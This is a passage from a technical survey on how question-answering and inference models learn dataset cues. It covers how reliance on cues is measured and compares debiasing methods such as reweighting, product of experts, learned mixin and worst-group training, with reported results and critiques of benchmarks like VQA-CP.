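A lower Prediction bias isn't always an improvement. If further training reduced accuracy in the first group from 86% to 80% and left the second at 76%, the ranges would overlap and Prediction bias would be zero, even though the model had become worse on the easy questions and no better on the hard ones. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report accuracy in the weaker group.

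The two groups may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to cues. To check this, Mikula and colleagues calculated Prediction bias for people too, using the answers that three people had given to each question in the Stanford validation set. People's scores differed considerably only for answer length. They did worse on questions with long answers, probably because it is less clear where a long answer should begin and end. Most models had a similar gap, so the models' gap is poor evidence that they learned a cue.

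Larger models and more pretraining generally reduced Prediction bias, though not for every cue. RoBERTa-large averaged 1.2 points less than RoBERTa-base. Mikula and colleagues also tested two instruction-following models without fine-tuning them on the Stanford dataset. Flan-T5, whose earlier training included that dataset, came close to the human level on average, while T0 relied on the cues more than the fine-tuned models did.

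The same approach could measure count bias if the questions were split by number of gold answers. The Stanford validation set can't be used for this because it doesn't record complete sets of several answers, so the group of questions with several answers would be empty. A test set with both kinds of question would also need a human reference level, since finding every answer takes more work than finding one.

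### Whether out-of-distribution scores reveal reliance on cues

Researchers more often measure robustness by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. This assumes that cues from the first dataset won't work on the second, so a model that depends on them will score badly. The assumption fails if the two datasets share the cues.

Wu and colleagues tested their Natural Questions bias models on six other datasets. The overlap model scored 57.6% on a dataset of questions about relations between entities, and between 14.6% and 25.9% on the other five. A model that relied heavily on overlap could therefore look robust or fragile, depending on the test dataset.

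Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked ten models trained on the Stanford dataset in two ways. The models included five of the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face. One ranking used exact match on five outside datasets: TriviaQA, NewsQA, Natural Questions, SearchQA (built from search-engine results) and AdversarialQA (questions that people wrote to fool a model). The other used the models' reliance on five cues, measured by the method of Mikula and colleagues but expressed as a percentage drop in accuracy.

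They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on about 38 pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 25, just over half.

They also trained a large RoBERTa model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same kinds of cue. The table gives both results. For TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, the correlations in the paper's figure and table differ, so both appear here, with the figure's value first.

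| Dataset | τ between test score and low reliance on cues | Average drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| Stanford validation set (training row: Stanford dataset) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

Scores on Natural Questions had almost no relation to reliance on cues, and scores on SearchQA had little. Scores on the Stanford dataset's own validation set were more informative than either, even though that set is in-distribution. For example, a large T5 model had the best score on Natural Questions, 67.8%, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.65% when the cues didn't work, compared with 3.61% for the model that relied on them least.

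The second column shows that models trained on the other datasets rely on the same cues. Mikula and colleagues had also found that a model trained on TriviaQA relied more on every cue they had identified than one trained on the Stanford dataset. Although TriviaQA was the best dataset for testing reliance in the later study, training on it produced a drop nearly five times as large as training on the Stanford dataset did.

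That last comparison is less certain than it looks, because Štefánik and colleagues measured all the drops on the Stanford validation set. A model trained on TriviaQA may do especially badly on the harder group there because the passages are unfamiliar.

The correlations are also imprecise. Even for unrelated rankings of ten models, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The difference between 0.70 for the Stanford validation set and 0.81 for TriviaQA amounts to two or three pairs of models being ordered differently, so it is weak evidence that TriviaQA is the better test. The gap between these datasets and Natural Questions is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Some of the high correlations may reflect model quality, since larger models tend to score better across datasets and rely less on these cues.

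Štefánik and colleagues started with seven cues and kept the five that had a significant effect on most of the models. Answer position is not among the five, which fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT has no position gap after training on the full Stanford dataset. However, position was usually the easiest cue to learn when the training data contained no counterexamples.

None of these tests could detect count bias, because all of them accept a single span as a complete answer.

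## Debiasing with a model of the cue

Debiasing methods try to stop a model from relying on a cue. Many begin with a bias model, which is built to use only the cue. Its predictions control how much the main model learns from each training example, and at test time only the main model answers. Researchers have tried this on word overlap, answer type and similar cues.

### Why ordinary training favours the cue

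Under cross-entropy, each training example raises the score of its gold answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that answer. This factor is 0.5 when *p* = 0.5, but falls to 0.01 if the model picks up a cue that takes *p* to 0.99. The model then learns almost nothing more from the example, even if it still ignores most of the question.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one of its experiments, a network trained on pictures with brightened dogs and darkened cats learned to tell them apart by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example with two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, a small network needs both coordinates to separate the classes and learns both. If the points are shifted slightly, the horizontal coordinate is enough to bring the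 loss close to zero, and the network ignores the vertical one.

Counterexamples counteract this. If the cue leads a model to give the gold answer a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, as strong as the combined push of 99 biased examples at *p* = 0.99. This is probably part of why BERT showed no position gap after training on the full Stanford dataset. Debiasing methods give counterexamples even more influence relative to biased examples.

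### Four ways to use a bias model

Let *y* be the gold answer, and let *b*(*c*) and *p*(*c*) be the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to answer *c*.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias model's probability for the gold answer, so examples that the cue solves count for less:

loss = −(1 − *b*(*y*)) log *p*(*y*)

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and trains the main model on the combined prediction:

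*p̂*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) *b*(*c*) / Σₖ *p*(*k*) *b*(*k*)

loss = −log *p̂*(*y*)

The bias model stays fixed and already supplies whatever the cue can predict, so the main model can lower the loss only by learning something else. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) shows that the main model's gradient on an example is zero when the bias model is certain of the gold answer, and is the ordinary gradient when the bias model gives every answer the same probability.

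Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed the learned mixin, which lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each input *x*:

*p̂*(*c*) ∝ *p*(*c*) *b*(*c*)^*g*(*x*)

The network computes *g*(*x*) from its internal state, and a softplus function keeps it from going negative. Setting *g* = 1 gives the plain product, and *g* = 0 gives ordinary training. The main model can therefore learn the cue itself and set *g* to zero, which turns off the debiasing. This sometimes happened. To discourage it, Clark and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the entropy of the bias model's scaled prediction. The entropy is highest at *g* = 0, where that prediction is uniform, so the penalty pushes *g* up.

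Confidence regularization, a method by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, changes the targets instead. An ordinarily trained teacher model gives each answer a probability *t*(*c*), and the main model learns to match a softened version:

*s*(*c*) = *t*(*c*)^(1 − β) / Σₖ *t*(*k*)^(1 − β)

In Wu and colleagues' version, β is *b*(*y*) when the bias model's top answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The main model still trains on biased examples, but with targets that lower its confidence.

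Suppose a question has two candidate answers. The bias model gives 0.9 to the answer the cue suggests and 0.1 to the other, while the main model gives each 0.5. Under the product, the combined prediction is 0.9 and 0.1. The push on the gold answer's score, which would be 0.5 without the bias model, is therefore 0.1 when the cue is right and 0.9 when the cue is wrong. The table compares the methods, assuming that the teacher gives the gold answer 0.95 in both cases. The last column shows the average push towards the cue's answer if the cue is right 90% of the time.

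| Method | Push on gold answer, cue right | Push on gold answer, cue wrong | Average push towards the cue's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reweighting | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Learned mixin, *g* = 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards the cue. Reweighting and the product cancel that push exactly, because the bias model gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.9, which is how often the cue is right. With *g* = 2, the learned mixin overcorrects and teaches the main model to avoid the cue's answer, which matters for some of the results below.

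### Artificial cues

Clark and colleagues first tested the methods on cues they had added themselves, so they could compare each result with training without a cue. They used natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue was a token at the start of the second sentence, chosen at random in the test data. The table gives test accuracy.

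| Method | Token usually gives the label | Token usually rules out a label | Token is reliable only on some examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 |
| Product of experts | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 |
| Learned mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 |
| Training with a random token | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 |

Reweighting works poorly when the token rules out one label. Two labels remain, so the bias model assigns the gold label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, and all the examples get nearly equal weights. The product of experts instead uses the bias model's whole distribution, including the low probability of the excluded label.

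The last cue breaks the product's assumption that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. A second token, which was not given to the bias model, indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model learned to offset the bias model's wrong prediction. It gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of only 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it about 33%. The learned mixin avoided this by setting *g* to almost exactly zero when the first token was unreliable and to about 1.9 otherwise.

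### Adversarial question answering

For extractive question answering, Clark and colleagues trained on the Stanford dataset and tested on passages to which Jia and Liang had added a misleading sentence. Their bias model scored each sentence by its word overlap with the question, weighting rare words more heavily, and gave every word in a sentence the same score. They applied the methods separately to the start and the end of the answer. The table gives F1 scores.

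| Method | Passages with a misleading sentence | Ordinary development set |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| Reweighting | 41.55 | 80.59 |
| Product of experts | 47.17 | 78.63 |
| Learned mixin | 42.25 | 80.39 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 51.84 | 75.94 |

The best method gains 9.3 points on the adversarial test but loses 4.7 on ordinary passages. Without the penalty, the learned mixin does not help, because the average *g* is only 0.13, compared with 5.16 with the penalty.

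Two choices make the 9-point gain larger than a user could expect. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set because they had no suitable validation data. The best strength ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments, so it would be hard to guess. They also left pronouns and numbers out of the overlap score because the misleading sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. When they included all words, the gain fell to 5.8 points and the loss on ordinary passages rose to 6.5 points. The product needs no penalty tuning, and its gain was 4.6 points with pronouns and numbers left out and 1.9 points with all words included.

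A second experiment had a better trade-off. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about locations from the TriviaQA training data and tested on those questions. The bias model's only input was whether each word belonged to the name of a person, a place or another kind of entity. The product raised exact match on location questions from 41.23% to 44.42%, and the score on the ordinary development set rose slightly too, from 59.27% to 60.02%. The learned mixin with its penalty reached 47.77% on locations but lost 1.5 points on the development set. When they held out questions about people instead, the product gained less than a point.

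### Several cues at once

Most questions that one cue solves are also useful for learning the task, so discounting them all is expensive. Wu and colleagues address this by combining the four bias models that they used to count biased examples. Each bias model *k* gives an example a weight β*ₖ*, as in confidence regularization, and they combine the weights as follows:

*F* = minₖ [(1 − EM*ₖ* / EM*ₜ*) × β*ₖ*]

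EM*ₖ* and EM*ₜ* are the exact-match scores of the bias model and the teacher on the whole dataset. If a bias model scores 30% and the teacher 60%, the factor in brackets halves that bias model's weight. A very common cue therefore gets less weight. *F* then replaces β in the softened targets.

Taking the minimum makes the method cautious. If any of the four bias models gets an example wrong, *F* is zero and the targets don't change. Even on Natural Questions, all four are right on fewer than a quarter of the examples, so most of the training data is unaffected.

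The table gives exact match for BERT trained on Natural Questions. The out-of-distribution score is the average over six other datasets. Debiased focal loss is an earlier method that handles several cues by averaging their weights.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 63.66 | 33.99 |
| Confidence regularization, overlap only | 58.32 | 34.28 |
| Debiased focal loss, all four cues | 64.32 | 34.35 |
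| Wu and colleagues' softened targets, all four cues | 64.95 | 36.35 |

Discounting the overlap cue alone lowers the in-distribution score by 5.3 points and barely raises scores elsewhere. The combined method gains 1.3 and 2.4 points, but both gains are below one point when the training set is TriviaQA.

It is unclear how much of this comes from removing cues. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single gold answer, so learning from them can help even without debiasing. Another version of the method, which reweights the loss, raised the out-of-distribution score by 1.72 points. When Wu and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with gold answers in that version, the score fell by 1.95 points, more than the whole gain. To judge the debiasing itself, the right comparison would be a model trained on the teacher's probabilities without bias weights.

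The gains from debiasing follow the pattern expected if cues matter. Debiasing changed scores by no more than half a point when models were trained on NewsQA, which has few biased examples. Among the test sets, it helped least on questions about relations between entities, where the overlap cue also works well. But adding training data made a much larger difference. Without debiasing, a model trained on five datasets averaged 44.08% on the same six test sets, ten points more than the one trained on Natural Questions.

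Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, applied the same approach to ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model from 2020. These are their F1 scores:

| Training | Stanford development set | Misleading sentences, main test | Misleading sentences, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Stanford dataset | 85.9 | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| Debiased, Stanford dataset | 86.5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
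| Debiased, with HotpotQA added | 86.8 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Debiased, five datasets | 87.4 | 62.0 | 71.5 |

The largest gain is 2.6 points, but debiasing on the Stanford dataset accounts for only 1.0 of it, and that step also includes learning from a teacher. The other 1.6 points came with the four added datasets. Wang and Lee examined 100 of the original model's errors on the adversarial tests and attributed 61 of them to word overlap. The final model corrected seven of the 100 errors but left 57 of the 61 overlap errors uncorrected.

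### Whether the targeted cue goes away

Mikula and colleagues tested whether debiasing removes the cue it targets, using Prediction bias, their measure of the accuracy gap between questions where a cue works and those where it fails. They trained BERT on the Stanford dataset with the learned mixin, with confidence regularization and with resampling, which repeats examples from the smaller of the two groups until the groups are the same size.

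Only resampling consistently lowered the targeted Prediction bias. The learned mixin lowered it most on average but often reduced in-distribution accuracy. Confidence regularization sometimes raised Prediction bias. When the targeted cue was the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, Prediction bias rose by 1.1 points, yet the average F1 on three other datasets rose by 2.8.

Reducing reliance on one cue also tended to increase reliance on others. Even where each method worked best on its target cue, Prediction bias for the remaining cues rose by an average of 0.31 points with confidence regularization, 0.38 with resampling and 0.6 with the learned mixin. These increases are small, but they count against the idea that a model prevented from using one cue will use the intended solution instead.

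Mikula and colleagues report an average out-of-distribution change of +2.33 points for confidence regularization and −5.31 for the learned mixin, but the changes differ across test datasets. The table shows the change in F1 on each dataset, averaged over the six cues they targeted.

| Method | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Learned mixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
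| Confidence regularization | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

Most of the difference between the methods comes from Natural Questions, and the later study by Štefánik and colleagues found almost no relation between scores on that dataset and reliance on cues. None of the methods makes a difference on AdversarialQA. The averages are therefore poor evidence about whether any of the methods removes cues.

The learned mixin may also have performed worse because of its settings. Mikula and colleagues chose the settings for both methods on the word-distance cue, and both did best out-of-distribution on that cue. They found that the best values differed between cues, and that the penalty strength Clark and colleagues had used, 2.0, was far from the best value for their own bias model, 0.4. Training took about 3.5 times as long to converge with the learned mixin and four times as long with confidence regularization.

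### The disputed tests in visual question answering

The largest reported gains come from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Many questions have a typical answer, such as "tennis" for "What sport", and a model can learn to give it without looking at the picture. The VQA-CP dataset penalizes this by making the frequency of each answer differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

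Clark and colleagues used a bias model that saw only the question type, which was determined by the question's first few words. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.18% to 48.69% with the learned mixin and 52.05% with the penalty. Reweighting and the plain product each gained less than a point. The best earlier method had reached 42.33%.

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues argue that such scores say little about generalization, for three reasons:

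- The builders of VQA-CP assigned questions to training or test by question type and answer, which made the answer frequencies in the two sets roughly the inverse of each other. A method can score well by avoiding whatever was common in training.
- VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings and stopping points on the test set.
- To show that in-distribution accuracy hadn't suffered, researchers usually retrained on the original dataset, which has more balanced answers. That measures a different model from the one they had tested on VQA-CP.

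Teney and colleagues built baselines with no practical use. One picked answers at random based on the question type, without using the image, and another never gave its model's top-ranked answer. Some baselines beat the best published results on certain question types.

The learned mixin is vulnerable to the first objection. In the two-answer example, suppose the penalty keeps *g* at 2 and the main model has no information besides the cue. The combined prediction fits the data best when it gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.9, which requires the main model to give that answer 0.1. The main model has then learned the inverse of the training frequencies, whereas an unbiased model would give 0.5. This is a serious error in general but an advantage on VQA-CP. The real system treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision, so this calculation shows only how a large *g* can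 produce the effect.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a fairer test. They kept the natural training distribution and made nine test sets, each for a different cue based on question types, keywords, objects in the picture or combinations of these. For each cue, they grouped questions that shared a feature, such as the word "banana", and kept those with answers that were rare within their group. They used in-distribution validation data to choose models. The table compares a standard model, the same model with the learned mixin and penalty, and LXMERT, a model with much more pretraining on pictures and text.

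| Model | VQA-CP | Rare answers for the question type | Mean of all nine tests | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.57 | 32.43 | 46.80 | 65.20 |
| Standard with learned mixin and penalty | 52.01 | 33.36 | 45.85 | 56.89 |
| LXMERT | 47.19 | 36.46 | 53.70 | 72.21 |

The learned mixin raises accuracy by 10.4 points on VQA-CP but by only 0.9 on the new test for the same cue. It lowers accuracy on six of the nine tests, and by 8.3 points in-distribution. LXMERT does better on all the new tests than the base model with or without the learned mixin, but worse than the debiased model on VQA-CP, so VQA-CP ranks the models wrongly if the aim is to handle rare answers in general.

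Another debiasing method in the same comparison beat the standard model by 0.24 points across the nine tests when Si, Meng and colleagues chose the models using the test sets. When they used in-distribution validation data instead, the method trailed the standard model by 1.18 points.

### In-distribution losses and the choice of bias model

The criticism of VQA-CP applies less to HANS, a test of natural language inference made up of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. Models trained in the usual way tend to predict from this overlap that the first sentence implies the second. That prediction is right for some pairs and wrong for others, so a model can't do well just by reversing the cue. Clark and colleagues used simple reweighting to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.40% to 69.19%, while its in-distribution accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The learned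 mixin with its penalty reached only 66.15% on HANS. Results varied a good deal between runs, however.

Debiasing will probably lower in-distribution performance somewhat, because the cue does predict answers there. Performance also falls because, as He and colleagues point out, examples that the bias model solves contribute little to training, which effectively shrinks the dataset. Deleting those examples is worse. On one inference dataset, a classifier that ignored word order was right 81.2% of the time, so deleting everything it solved would leave roughly a fifth of the data.

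Confidence regularization is partly a response to this problem, since it keeps biased examples in training. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that it raised accuracy on HANS from 63.05% to 70.51% and in-distribution accuracy from 83.78% to 84.74%. So debiasing doesn't have to lower in-distribution accuracy. But on a fact-checking task in the same study, confidence regularization lowered in-distribution accuracy and also lowered accuracy on the test for cues, from 58.34% to 55.65%.

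Zhao and colleagues' main subject is the bias model itself. Most researchers had assumed that a very simple one would capture a cue. For word overlap in natural language inference, Zhao and colleagues combined products of experts with bias models of different sizes and measured accuracy on counterexamples:

| Bias model | In-distribution | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.78 | 28.60 |
| Logistic regression | 83.52 | 38.87 |
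| Smallest BERT | 80.02 | 45.27 |
| Full-size BERT | 82.71 | 37.77 |

The smallest BERT helped most here, while a full-size BERT was best for one of the cues in fact-checking. A bias model that is too weak misses the cue, and one that is too strong also learns parts of the task, which leaves the main model with less training signal for those parts. Zhao and colleagues picked the best size by accuracy on counterexamples, so their approach requires knowing the cue and having labelled examples where it fails. Clark and colleagues had the same difficulty with the entropy penalty.

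### More recent models

Much of the evidence above comes from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, and current work still uses small models. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that debiasing ELECTRA-small reduced its agreement with a bias model from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%. This is weak evidence. Despite the title, the formula reweights examples, and it gives less weight to every example on which the bias model is confident, including those it gets wrong. Those confident mistakes are the counterexamples that other methods try to emphasize. Lower agreement is also not always better, since a perfect model would still agree with the bias model whenever the bias model was right. The paper gives the bias model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another,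 so the ideal level of agreement is unclear.

Other recent methods don't use a bias model. *DBR* (2025) masks words strongly associated with a label and trains the model to make similar predictions with and without them. The method requires a cue that consists of particular words, so it doesn't apply to a habit of giving one answer.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) tests a method on three instruction-tuned language models, which still pick up cues when developers fine-tune them on a biased dataset. The method uses a singular value decomposition to split the change in weights from fine-tuning into components, and keeps only the largest. The idea is that fine-tuning stores most of the task in the large components and much of the cue in the small ones. The method needs no retraining, extra data or labels for which examples are biased. The paper reports that the gap due to the cue shrank for every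 combination of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The gap shrank most, by a factor of five, on a dataset of online comments. These are classification tasks with a fixed set of labels, so they don't test whether a model returns a complete list. The paper also predicts that the method will fail if fine-tuning teaches only the cue, because the large components will then contain nothing useful.

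## Training sets without counterexamples

Debiasing methods work by giving counterexamples more influence, but single-answer data has none for the rule "return one item and stop".

When a question has only one correct answer, a model that returns only its best answer and a model that returns every correct answer give the same output and get the same loss. If the whole training set consists of such questions, the two models have the same loss on every example. Reweighting the examples, sorting them into groups or adding a bias model doesn't break the tie, because these methods only change how the training losses count.

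Some single-answer datasets include questions with several correct answers but record only one. On those questions, a model that returns every correct answer gets a higher loss than one that returns only the recorded answer, and giving the questions more weight increases the penalty.

### Reweighting

Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, 20 of which have several gold answers, and the test set has equal numbers of both kinds. Reweighting can correct for this mismatch by multiplying the loss on each multi-answer question by 25 and the loss on each of the other 980 by 0.51. Each group then has a total weight of about 500.

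The drawback is that 20 questions now determine half of the loss. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ² = 1,000² / (20 × 25² + 980 × 0.51²) ≈ 78

The table shows what happens as multi-answer questions become rarer.

| Multi-answer questions in 1,000 | Weight of each | Weight of each single-answer question | Effective sample size |
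|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.56 | 360 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.51 | 78 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0 | none exists | 0.50 | – |

Reweighting is nearly useless when the training set has only one multi-answer question, and impossible when it has none. In the second case, the weight would be 500 divided by zero, and there would be no loss from multi-answer questions to multiply by it.

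Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove a general version of this. The ideal weight for an input *x* with gold answer *y* is the ratio of its test probability to its training probability:

*w*(*x*, *y*) = *p*_test(*x*, *y*) / *p*_train(*x*, *y*)

If the training support includes the whole test support, the weighted training loss equals the expected test loss for every model. Otherwise, the weighted loss is always too low, because it leaves out the cases that never occur in training. With a single-answer training set and the same half-and-half test, the two losses are:

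expected test loss = 0.5 × loss on single-answer questions + 0.5 × loss on multi-answer questions

weighted training loss = 0.5 × loss on single-answer questions

The second line is half the ordinary training loss, so it has the same minimum. Reweighting a single-answer dataset this way is therefore equivalent to ordinary training.

A model may still do well on the missing cases by luck. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue points in four squares, arranged two by two. The training data covers only the two squares on the left, where red is at the top and blue at the bottom. A model learns a horizontal boundary and extends it to the right. If the squares on the right have the same colours as those beside them, it classifies every point correctly. If their colours are swapped, its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The training data is the same in both versions,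 so it can't be used to determine which colours the squares on the right have.

Fang and colleagues' remedy requires a few labelled examples from the test distribution. Their program picks out the examples whose inputs seem unlike the training data and adds them directly to the training loss. In the example with the squares, four labelled points were enough, one in each square. The program uses only the inputs to pick examples because Fang and colleagues consider it very rare for the possible labels to change when the inputs don't. But that happens if a training set answers the Canadian question with "English" and a test set gives both languages.

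### Worst-group training

Worst-group training doesn't need a weight chosen in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimize the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss, *n*_g is the number of training examples in group *g*, and the sum runs over those examples. During training, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

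This can work well even if a group is very small. In MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether they contained a negation word. The smallest group, in which the first sentence implies the second despite a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The table gives test accuracy for BERT.

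| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| More weight on small groups | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Worst-group | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On a dataset of bird photographs, worst-group training raised the lowest group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, even though the smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

These gains depend on stopping training early or penalizing large weights. Without either, a big network can fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss of every group close to zero and leaves worst-group training with little to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on MultiNLI with standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with worst-group training and 65.7% with ordinary training.

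Worst-group training protects against test sets that mix the training groups in new proportions. For example, if a single-answer dataset is grouped by whether the answer is in the first sentence, the method would protect against a test set where the answer is never in the first sentence. But no mixture of single-answer groups contains a multi-answer question. A group with no examples has no average loss (*n*_g is zero), so it can never be the worst group. If the groups are based on the number of gold answers, a single-answer dataset has only one group, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

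Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In three, the test set has features, such as certain image backgrounds, that never appear in training. The worst-group scores on these three were 76.4, 31.1 and 31.1 for worst-group training, and 76.8, 35.0 and 27.7 for ordinary training. No method in the main results table beat ordinary training on all three, although several clearly helped on datasets with a misleading cue or a rare class. The three datasets contain images, and the methods had only class labels to form groups, so this is indirect evidence about question answering.

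### A bias model that is always right

The product of experts, which trains the main model on its predictions multiplied by those of a bias model, can instead prevent the main model from learning anything about the number of answers. After a generative model writes its first answer, it must either stop or continue. Let *p* be the main model's probability of stopping, *b* the bias model's and *p̂* the combined one. On a single-answer example, training raises the main model's score for stopping in proportion to 1 − *p̂*. A bias model trained on single-answer data can come to assign stopping a probability of 1, so that *b* = 1. Then *p̂* = 1 for any *p* above zero, and both the loss on this decision and its gradient are zero, whether the main model currently tends to give one answer or ten.

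In the dataset with 20 multi-answer questions in 1,000, by contrast, the bias model's best constant guess is *b* = 0.98. If *p* is 0.5, *p̂* is also 0.98, so each single-answer question pushes the main model towards stopping by 0.02, and each multi-answer question pushes it towards continuing by 0.98. The totals are 980 × 0.02 and 20 × 0.98, which are both 19.6. Because these pushes cancel overall, the main model can reduce the loss only by learning to recognize the 20 multi-answer questions, for example by their wording or by a list in the passage. It can't learn to do this from a dataset that has only single-answer questions.

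Making the bias model less certain doesn't help. With *b* = 0.9, every single-answer example pushes the main model towards stopping by 0.1, and no example pushes the other way. Reweighting by 1 − *b* doesn't add a push the other way either. The learned mixin can also reduce the bias model's influence, but this brings it closer to ordinary training, which pushes towards stopping even harder.

A gradient of zero could still be useful, because it has the same effect as leaving the decision to stop out of the loss. A pretrained model that can already write complete lists might then keep more of that ability, although changes to the rest of the network could still affect it. This benefit doesn't apply to an extractive model that can return only one span, because it doesn't decide when to stop.

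### Removing the counterexamples from a dataset

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) took the opposite approach to most work on dataset bias. They removed almost all counterexamples from the training set and kept only counterexamples in the test set. They used three natural language inference datasets and one paraphrase detection dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, but did not test question answering.

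They used a RoBERTa model to find counterexamples in three ways:

- **Training difficulty:** They recorded how much probability the model gave the correct label after each pass through the data. The examples with the lowest average counted as counterexamples.
- **Partial input:** They did the same with a model that saw only the second sentence of an inference pair or the first question of a question pair.
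- **Minority examples:** They sorted the examples into ten clusters based on the model's internal representations. In MultiNLI and the question pairs, an example counted as a counterexample if its label was not the most common one in its cluster. In the other two datasets, only the least common label counted.

The remaining biased examples made up 79% to 87% of each training set. Reif and Schwartz trained larger models on them and measured how far accuracy on the counterexamples fell compared with training on the full dataset. The table gives the mean drop in percentage points across the four datasets.

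| Way of finding counterexamples | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training difficulty | 8.4 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Partial input | 16.2 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| Minority examples | 32.5 | 31.1 | 31.8 |

The models still did well on the usual tests. RoBERTa's accuracy on the standard MultiNLI test fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%, so that score alone would hardly show a problem. But on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap to judge inference, RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

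The size of these drops depends a good deal on the method. Reif and Schwartz chose the clustering settings that produced the largest drop on another dataset, so 31.8 points isn't an estimate of the typical drop from dataset bias. Examples that are hard for a model may also be unclear or mislabeled, which would explain some of the low scores even after full training.

They then applied a debiasing method and a data filter to the biased training sets from the minority-example split. The debiasing method trained a bias model briefly on a small sample and gave less weight to the examples it found easy. The filter kept the third of the examples on which a model's confidence varied most during training. These are RoBERTa's accuracies on the counterexamples:

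| Training | MultiNLI | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Biased examples | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| Biased examples, with debiasing | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| Biased examples, with filtering | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Random sample of the same size | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Full training set | 71.9 | 73.5 |

Debiasing and filtering improved results by at most 1.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Training on the random sample worked nearly as well as training on the full set, so the problem was the lack of counterexamples, not the smaller amount of data. On the question pairs, the biased model did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which means it was following cues to the wrong answer.

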